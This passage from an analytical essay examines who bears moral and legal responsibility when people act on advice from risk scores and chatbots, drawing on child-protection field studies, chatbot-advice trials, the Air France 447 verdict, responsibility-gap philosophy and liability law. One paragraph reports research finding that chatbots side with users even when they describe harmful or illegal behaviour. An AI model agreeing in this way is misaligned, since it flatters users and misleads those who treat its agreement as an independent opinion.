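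De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores in 11,802 cases and compared them with the scores workers had been shown. Workers' decisions followed the corrected scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

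Workers also rejected some false alarms, though they were better at recognising when a score was too low than when it was too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory in error. But when a score was too high and still below the top range, they made about the same decisions as they did on correctly scored cases.

This is some of the best evidence that people in a real workplace can judge independently of a score. Workers didn't have to know about the fault to do so, because one who heard about a serious injury, or read the family's history for herself, had grounds to investigate whatever the score. She also had the skill to act on those grounds, because she had done the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who had only worked with the tool would do as well, but they can't tell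 from their data.

Another limitation is that the corrected score is only a prediction. Some scores also changed because records changed as a case developed, for instance when a different adult became the suspected abuser. An investigation could cause such a change, which would make the corrected score appear to match the worker's decision better than it did. The researchers think these changes probably affected the scores much less than the fault did.

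The figures are less informative about how free workers were to disagree. Workers screened out about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, so the need for approval didn't always stop them from disagreeing. But nobody knows how many didn't ask because it would take time or annoy the supervisor. A county could study this by comparing cases that scored 17 and 18 for the risk of entering care. The predicted risks are similar, so a jump in investigations at 18 would suggest that the label or the approval rule was influencing workers.

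### A field experiment in Colorado

The Allegheny study can't show whether giving workers the tool made children better off. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which calls to investigate. For about half the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children.

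The teams had more freedom than the workers in Allegheny County. Managers encouraged them to look at the score but didn't require it, and they needed no special approval to depart from it. They recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. The tool didn't use the allegation in the current call, so the teams always had information that it lacked. Their training included examples in which the score should not determine the decision, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

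Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital visits that are more common among maltreated children, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs. Their combined index of these visits was 0.05 standard deviations lower for families whose scores the teams could see. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Hospital admissions with injuries were 21 per cent lower, a difference that would arise by chance 7 per cent of the time on the same basis. The evidence is encouraging but would be much stronger if another county repeated the result.

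Teams investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate those with high scores, so the improvement didn't come from following the scores. But the teams do seem to have chosen better, since the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer of these hospital visits, and investigators found more injuries among those they did visit. The teams' notes mentioned family structure and recent changes slightly more often, which suggests that a quick summary of a family's history left them more time to discuss the new allegation.

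Douer and Meyer's entropy measure would assign the workers nearly all the responsibility, with or without the tool, because the scores hardly predicted whom the teams investigated. The tool appears to have helped, but an organisation that judged it by how often workers followed it would have concluded that it was useless.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly, because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the software decide. The trial supports the claim that advice can improve decisions while workers keep their discretion, but it doesn't show that discretion caused the improvement, since every team had it. Judges in Dane County were also free to depart from the scores they were given, and researchers found no clear improvement there.

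### Personal advice from chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has studied how often people act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK population (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a popular model. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

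Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the control group, which suggests that much of the high figure is largely unrelated to discussing personal problems. People followed advice slightly more often if the chatbot had personal information about them (77.7 per cent compared with 73.6). Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice.

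The participants may have had good reasons to follow the advice. It was mostly safe, and the researchers found potentially harmful content in only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages. A filter replaced those messages before anyone saw them, so the study can't show whether people would have rejected dangerous advice. The study also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. The advice brought them no greater lasting gain in well-being than a conversation about hobbies.

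Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a longer trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. People came to see the chatbot as more competent, useful and close mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it had information about them. The paper also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice if the chatbot justified it badly, so they don't accept everything. But a chatbot can also give a good-sounding reason for a bad recommendation.

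A chatbot's information about a personal problem comes largely from the person asking. If she leaves out her part in a quarrel, the advice will be based on her version. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that chatbots tended to side with users even when those users described harmful or illegal behaviour. A user who takes this agreement as a second opinion may only be hearing her own opinion again. The agreement confirms her view no more than an official confirms a score by copying it.

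### When the advised person is a layperson

A private person who follows a chatbot's advice has no role responsibility for doing so, because nobody has appointed her to protect other people from its mistakes. She also has no training, and no organisation is obliged to give her time, a colleague to consult or figures on how often the chatbot is wrong. A hospital that buys an untested system fails its nurses, but no employer is to blame in this way when someone at home asks a chatbot about her chest pain.

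She usually bears most of the harm as well. If she gives up a secure job on a chatbot's advice and regrets it, it seems more useful to ask whether it's fair to leave her with the loss than whether she is to blame, because she has wronged nobody. Whether it's fair depends partly on whether she understood the risk, and partly on what the developer did, which is the issue in lawsuits against chatbot makers.

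Things are different when a user's decision affects someone else. A father who asks a chatbot how much medicine to give his daughter has a duty to her, though not a professional one. He can read the dose on the packet, and he is at fault if he doesn't. If he asks whether her rash is dangerous, he may be able to check the answer only by seeing a doctor. He would be at fault for not doing so if it was easy, but much less so if the nearest appointment was three weeks away.

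Her ability to judge independently therefore varies with the question. She knows best what she wants from a career and can reject advice that ignores it, but she is badly placed to assess a drug interaction. A general warning, like Wisconsin's cautions about COMPAS, doesn't help people pick out the wrong answers. Luettgau and colleagues told all their participants to treat the advice with caution, and most followed it anyway.

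Freedom to disagree seems easier to establish for someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice, because no manager will discipline her for ignoring it. But if she can't afford a lawyer or wait for a doctor, she may have no usable alternative to the chatbot's advice, much like a judge who can't adjourn.

### What would count as proof

| Use | Evidence that the person could judge independently | Evidence that she could disagree without penalty |
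|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | The police could obtain evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's looks, and the detective had time to look for it | Detectives can drop a lead without approval, and those who do so are no worse off |
| Child-protection screening | Workers make sound decisions on cases with wrong scores, using the call and the family's records | Supervisors readily approve well-founded requests, and investigations don't jump at the score where approval becomes necessary |
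| Personal advice from a chatbot | She could check this particular answer against something other than the chatbot, and knew how | She had another source of help that she could afford and reach in time |

Independent judgment is easiest to check in police work, because the evidence is either in the file or missing. If it is missing, the detective may or may not be to blame, since she may have had no time to look for it. In child protection, a single case reveals little, so a county needs to examine many decisions to find out whether its workers can correct the scores.

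Proof is hardest to get in cases involving chatbots. The developer may have a record of the conversation, which could show whether the user asked questions or expressed doubts, but it won't show whether the user also asked a relative or read the packaging. A developer could run experiments to see how often ordinary users catch errors on different subjects, using invented problems to avoid harming anyone. If most people missed a certain kind of medical error, the developer would find it hard to argue that a particular user should have caught it.

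## Who answers when the advised person cannot

If an advised person could not test the advice, or would have suffered for rejecting it, it is a mistake to blame her for a harm she couldn't control. But excusing her without holding anyone else responsible is also a mistake, because it leaves the injured person with nobody to question, blame or sue. An organisation that wants somebody to answer for the harm will be tempted to blame her anyway, because her name is already on the decision.

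### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for accidents with automated systems over which they had limited control. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In these accidents, the person protects the technology's reputation for being faultless.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring this kind of aircraft. The handover also turned off the protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through his controls what the other was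 doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died.

The official French report named several causes, including the system's feedback to the crew and poor training, but American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". Elish argues that the certification rules also directed blame at the pilots, because under them an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can then be said to have failed.

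In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reached almost the opposite conclusion, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fining each the maximum of €225,000. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) explains that prosecutors had to prove both that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 for lack of proof that negligence caused the crash. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted, and said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* reported that both companies said they would appeal.

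The verdict shows that a court can treat one person's error as the result of somebody else's, which is what an injured person has to argue when an official has followed bad advice. It doesn't refute Elish, who was writing about public perceptions of blame and expected moral crumple zones to form soon after a publicised accident. The families needed 17 years to move the blame elsewhere. The verdict may go too far in the pilots' favour, since on Elish's own account they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

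Some accidents produce no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians largely escaped blame, partly because they could not have detected the software fault and partly because investigators had already traced it by the time the story became public. People who act on a system's advice are more exposed to blame, because a signed order looks like a choice even if the person who signed it knew as little about the fault as the technicians did.

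### An argument that nobody is to blame

When the advised person cannot answer for a harm, there may sometimes be no better candidate. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone ought to answer although nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines will create more and more of these gaps.

Matthias starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, which are control and knowledge. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The operator can learn from it what the machine will do, so she answers for the results as long as the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it learns in use, and nobody can read what a neural network has stored. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do,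 so neither has enough control to deserve blame. He also thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is software used in rural areas with no senior pathologist to diagnose lung cancer from tissue images. The programmers set it to avoid missing cancers, so it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people. Matthias says we can't fairly blame the programmers for choosing the less dangerous error if everybody knew the machine's limits. He rejects the idea of having a human expert verify each diagnosis because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. That reasoning doesn't apply to the many advisory systems that hospitals and courts use alongside experts. But his example is close to version B of the burglary case, where the court shows a score to a judge who has no way to check it.

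The weakest step in Matthias's argument is the move from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is to blame for it". He rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But a hospital that knows 3 per cent of its software's results are wrong can still make a bad decision about whether to have anyone check them. Matthias accepts something similar when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without properly advertising the dangers. His argument also fits some advisory systems poorly. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, is a fixed formula, so its developer can work out in advance what it will produce from any set of facts.

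### Replies to the responsibility gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) summarises his position as saying that there is nothing to bridge once we have clarified the concepts. This helps the man in the burglary case only if the process leads him to somebody who can explain and correct the error. If the judge refers him to the court's administrators, and they refer him to a developer that treats its method as a trade secret, he still has no explanation or correction, even if the concept of responsibility could cover one of them.

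The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can arise but thinks they needn't worry us. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes him as saying that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led an autonomous system to cause harm is "clearly" blameworthy. That leaves a gap only where everyone took proper care. To blame someone for a particular harm on this basis, we have to find a person who could have foreseen that general kind of harm and had a reasonable way to prevent it. His claim that the remaining gaps are harmless depends on developers and deployers staying careful when nobody can blame them, and on victims getting help in some other way.

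Champagne objects that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He seems right about the wording, but that doesn't show how serious the problem is. He also argues that it is a mistake to blame engineers for carelessness, because they can't foresee or limit what a truly autonomous machine will do. By this he means a machine with something like free will. No risk score is autonomous in that sense, so this argument doesn't excuse the developer of an advisory system.

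Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the debate's focus on control and knowledge a red herring, because evidence from cognitive science suggests that people often lack both even when no AI is involved. This is a good reason not to demand perfect insight from a judge, but whether a court gives her the file or withholds it still makes a difference, however imperfect her mind is. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some gaps, since handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. That might appeal to someone who has to choose which of two patients gets the last bed, but it gives no comfort to a man imprisoned because of someone else's criminal convictions.

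Another reply is that someone can take responsibility without having been at fault. Champagne mentions the proposal that a person accept blame in advance, which he and Ryan Tonkens have defended, and Maximilian Kiener, who suggests accepting it after the event. Before installing a system, a hospital might promise to investigate every serious error, explain it to the patient and pay for the harm. Such a promise is worth something only if whoever makes it does so freely and has the money and authority to keep it. A caseworker whose employer adds "the caseworker accepts responsibility" to her job description hasn't taken responsibility in this sense. Even a freely made promise doesn't prove that the person who made it deserves blame.

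The law has long allowed compensation without blame. Matthias notes that societies use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. Someone harmed can therefore have a claim even where philosophers find a gap in responsibility, depending on whom she sues and the kind of harm.

### Claims against the deployer

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. This rule, called *vicarious liability*, requires a wrong by the employee, so it may not apply when she had no chance of catching the system's error.

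The advised person may still be legally responsible, because the legal standard of care is less forgiving than moral judgement. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a monitoring tube into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the baby got too much oxygen. In 1986 the English Court of Appeal judged the doctor by the standard of his post and made no allowance for his inexperience. Most of the judges found that he had met that standard by asking a senior colleague to check, and that the colleague, who missed the mistake, had been negligent. An inexperienced doctor who asks nobody might therefore be legally negligent, and her employer liable, even if we would hardly blame her.

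The injured person can also sue the employer for its own negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost his leg after a doctor set it badly. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the jury could find the hospital itself negligent, for instance because it had too few trained nurses to notice that his circulation was failing. Someone suing over an advisory system could similarly argue that the employer was negligent in setting the workload, the targets or the rules on overriding the system.

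American courts sometimes decide what counts as careless with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a hospital's software advises on 10,000 patients a year and is seriously wrong about 100 of them. Doctors with 40 seconds for each patient catch 10 of the errors, and doctors with three minutes catch 60. The extra time comes to about 389 hours a year. At £100 an hour it would cost about £39,000 and prevent 50 injuries. If each injury costs a patient £20,000, the hospital is saving £39,000 by leaving its patients with £1 million in losses.

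Few hospitals have figures like these, though a test with inserted errors would supply some of them. The patient also has to show that the short review caused her own injury. In this example, slower doctors would still miss 40 of the 100 errors, so the hospital can argue that hers was one of them. Public bodies can add that they had no money for more staff, and English judges are often sympathetic to that argument. The claims that survived against UnitedHealth over nH Predict are for breach of contract and good faith, so they may never settle whether an employer is negligent if it sets staff a target for agreeing with software.

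### Claims against the developer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If the technology's complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it.

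The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. So unpredictability does not generally free the manufacturer from paying, although Matthias treats it as a reason to excuse the manufacturer. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the claimant by showing that a third party, such as a doctor, contributed to the damage.

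However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The preamble rules out claims that rest only on financial loss or discrimination, so someone wrongly refused a loan, a job or probation could not claim for that alone. It is also unclear when bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper wasn't a defective product although it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Under the new directive, information is still not a product but software is, and lawyers could describe a chatbot's medical advice as either information or software.

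A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in negligence claims. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by advisory systems lost less from this than others might have, because the preamble said there was no need to cover cases in which a system only gave advice and a human then acted. It reasoned that the damage could be traced to the human as easily as if no AI were involved. That reasoning fails whenever the human had no way to judge the advice.

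American courts have been reluctant to treat advice as a product. In New Jersey, June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, a tool a court had used when it released a man who then allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court rejected her claim in 2020. It held that the tool was not a product under state law, partly because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially and partly because it consists of information and recommendations.

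Developers may be easier to hold liable under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let his case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated to it their traditional task of screening out applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

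In *Mobley v. Workday*, as in the SCHUFA ruling, the software's influence matters more than who formally decides. If Workday's customers could show that their recruiters read every application and reached their own view, the claim that they had delegated hiring decisions to Workday would be much weaker. A developer that wants to avoid liability as an agent therefore has a reason to care how its customers use its software.

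Several families have sued chatbot makers after a death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blamed a role-playing chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that she could treat the app as a product for her claims about its design. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI denied causing it and pointed, among other things, to its warning that users should not rely on ChatGPT's output without independently verifying it.

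That warning assumes that users can check the answers, but many can't, least of all a teenager in distress. A developer can reasonably expect an adult to check a train time. But if the developer knows from its own data that users rarely check answers of a certain kind, or can't, the warning is a poor reason to reduce its responsibility for those answers.

### The learned intermediary

In most of the United States, a drug manufacturer can fulfil its duty to warn about a prescription drug by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor is a "learned intermediary" who knows both the drug and the patient and judges whether the drug is suitable. Courts have extended the doctrine to medical devices, and developers of clinical software would benefit from using it too. The doctrine is mainly a defence against claims that the manufacturer failed to warn, so a patient can usually still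 argue that the product itself was defective.

The doctrine makes sense only if a doctor exercises judgement, and courts have refused to apply it where no doctor did. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave a baby a polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. No doctor had weighed the risks for this child. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure that a warning reached her parents, since it had reason to know that clinics gave out the vaccine in this way. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a manufacturer must warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health-care providers won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

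A doctor with forty seconds and no access to the patient's results is not in a position to judge the software's advice. On this reasoning, a developer should lose the doctrine's protection if it knows that its customers use its software in a way that leaves doctors no room to judge. It would be a stretch to say that courts have adopted this view of software, but it follows from the reason for the doctrine.

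Warning the patient may not achieve much, since someone in an emergency department can't test the software either. It may be more useful to warn the hospital. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot, the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, because the hospital decides who may use the robot and with what training. A developer could similarly have to tell hospitals how long a doctor needs to check a recommendation. A hospital that ignored this information would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the errors.

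### The defence that the AI did it

A defendant could try to use the responsibility gap as a legal defence by arguing that the software caused the harm on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him.

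California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law creates no new duty and does not change what the claimant must prove. Defendants may still argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

The last exception matters most for advisory systems. Their developers and deployers rarely need to argue that the software acted alone, because they can argue that a human made the decision. AB 316 permits that argument, so a court still has to ask whether the human could judge the advice and was free to reject it.

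### The three versions of the judge

The judge keeps her role responsibility in every version of the burglary case, so she owes the man an explanation and, as far as the law allows, a correction. The administrators have role responsibility for the timetable and for choosing the tool, and in version C her superior has it for the tracking rule.

Blame changes more between the versions than the roles do. It falls mainly on the judge in version A, mainly on the administrators in version B unless the judge could have adjourned, and on both the judge and her superior in version C. The developer deserves some blame in every version if it matched records by name alone, which is a well-known source of error. The credit agency TransUnion flagged Sergio Ramirez to a car dealer as a possible terrorist because it had compared only first and last names, and a jury found against the company.

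Compensation follows a different pattern. American judges have absolute immunity from damages claims over their judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court applied it to a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. The burglar therefore can't sue the judge for damages in any version, even version A, where she is most to blame. English judges have similar protection. Immunity lets judges decide without fear of the losing side, and removing it would penalise decisions that ought to carry no penalty.

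The superior in version C has less protection. The Supreme Court held in *Forrester v. White* (1988) that a judge had no absolute immunity for dismissing a probation officer, because that was an administrative act. Tracking a colleague's departures from a score and setting a timetable also look administrative. But officials can claim qualified immunity, and the main federal civil-rights statute doesn't allow claims for damages against a state. The developer has no judicial immunity of its own, though it could argue that a score isn't a product or that the judge's decision broke the chain of causation. The causation argument is strongest in version A, where the judge could have caught the error, and weakest in version B.

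The man may well get no money from anyone. His best remedy is resentencing. The Supreme Court held in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948) that sentencing an unrepresented defendant on materially untrue assumptions about his criminal record violated due process. Resentencing can shorten his time in prison if somebody discovers the mistake soon enough.

### The same mistake in a hospital

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain. The hospital's software rates her "low risk" because it has used the blood results of another patient with the same name. The doctor sends her home, and she has a heart attack that prompt treatment would have prevented. The doctor holds role responsibility for the discharge, and judicial immunity does not protect the doctor, her employer or the vendor that developed the software.

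| Version | Who can fairly be blamed | Who could owe compensation | What the patient may struggle to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the doctor has the correct results and enough time, but drops her own suspicion when she sees the score | Mainly the doctor | The doctor, the hospital as her employer, and the vendor | That the vendor should still pay although the doctor could have caught the error |
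| B: the doctor has two minutes and can't open the results | Mainly the managers who set those conditions | The hospital for its own negligence, and the vendor | That a doctor with more time would have found the error |
| C: the doctor suspects an error but follows the score because managers question every override | The doctor and the managers | The doctor, the hospital on both grounds, and the vendor | That the override rule affected this decision |

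The vendor appears in every row because, if the hospital's records were in order, mixing up two patients is a fault in the software. Under the EU directive, the patient could claim from the vendor for her injury without proving that it was careless. In the United States, she would have to overcome the argument that advice isn't a product, and the RISE Act could remove the vendor's liability altogether.

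She can sue more than one defendant. Where several are liable for the same injury, many legal systems let her recover the full amount from one of them and leave the defendants to divide the cost. The division may depend on a contract in which the hospital agreed to cover the vendor's losses. In the United States, many doctors are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes. In England, the health service normally pays for the negligence of its hospital doctors, so the doctor in version A would be unlikely to pay the damages herself.

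### Would advised people become careless?

Shifting responsibility to deployers and developers might tempt people to stop checking the system's advice. If the hospital is always liable for errors, a tired doctor could accept every score to finish work on time.

Excusing every advised person would be a mistake, because there is evidence that people check more when they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of automation bias if they expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. Students accountable for other things, such as response speed, showed no such benefit. The rewards and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment also led people to reject more bad advice.

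But holding people accountable can improve only what they are able to do. Punishing the doctor in version B won't help her find results she can't open. It may make her order unnecessary tests for every patient, or follow the score more closely so that she can cite it in her defence. The jury studies suggest that following the score would be a sensible way for her to protect herself.

The hospital can also be careless. In the example with 10,000 patients, only the hospital can pay for the extra 389 hours of review. If the doctors bear the £1 million in losses, the hospital saves money by keeping the reviews short and has no reason to change the schedule. Making the hospital bear the losses gives it a reason to fund longer reviews and to find out which of its doctors aren't checking.

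The hospital's liability doesn't have to cancel the doctor's. Whoever pays the patient, she can still face discipline or lose her licence if she had the results in front of her and didn't look. But the hospital must first be able to show that she had the time to look and wouldn't have suffered for disagreeing. A deployer that keeps no record of either will find it difficult to discipline anyone fairly, and it is fair for the deployer to bear that difficulty, since its own poor record-keeping caused it.
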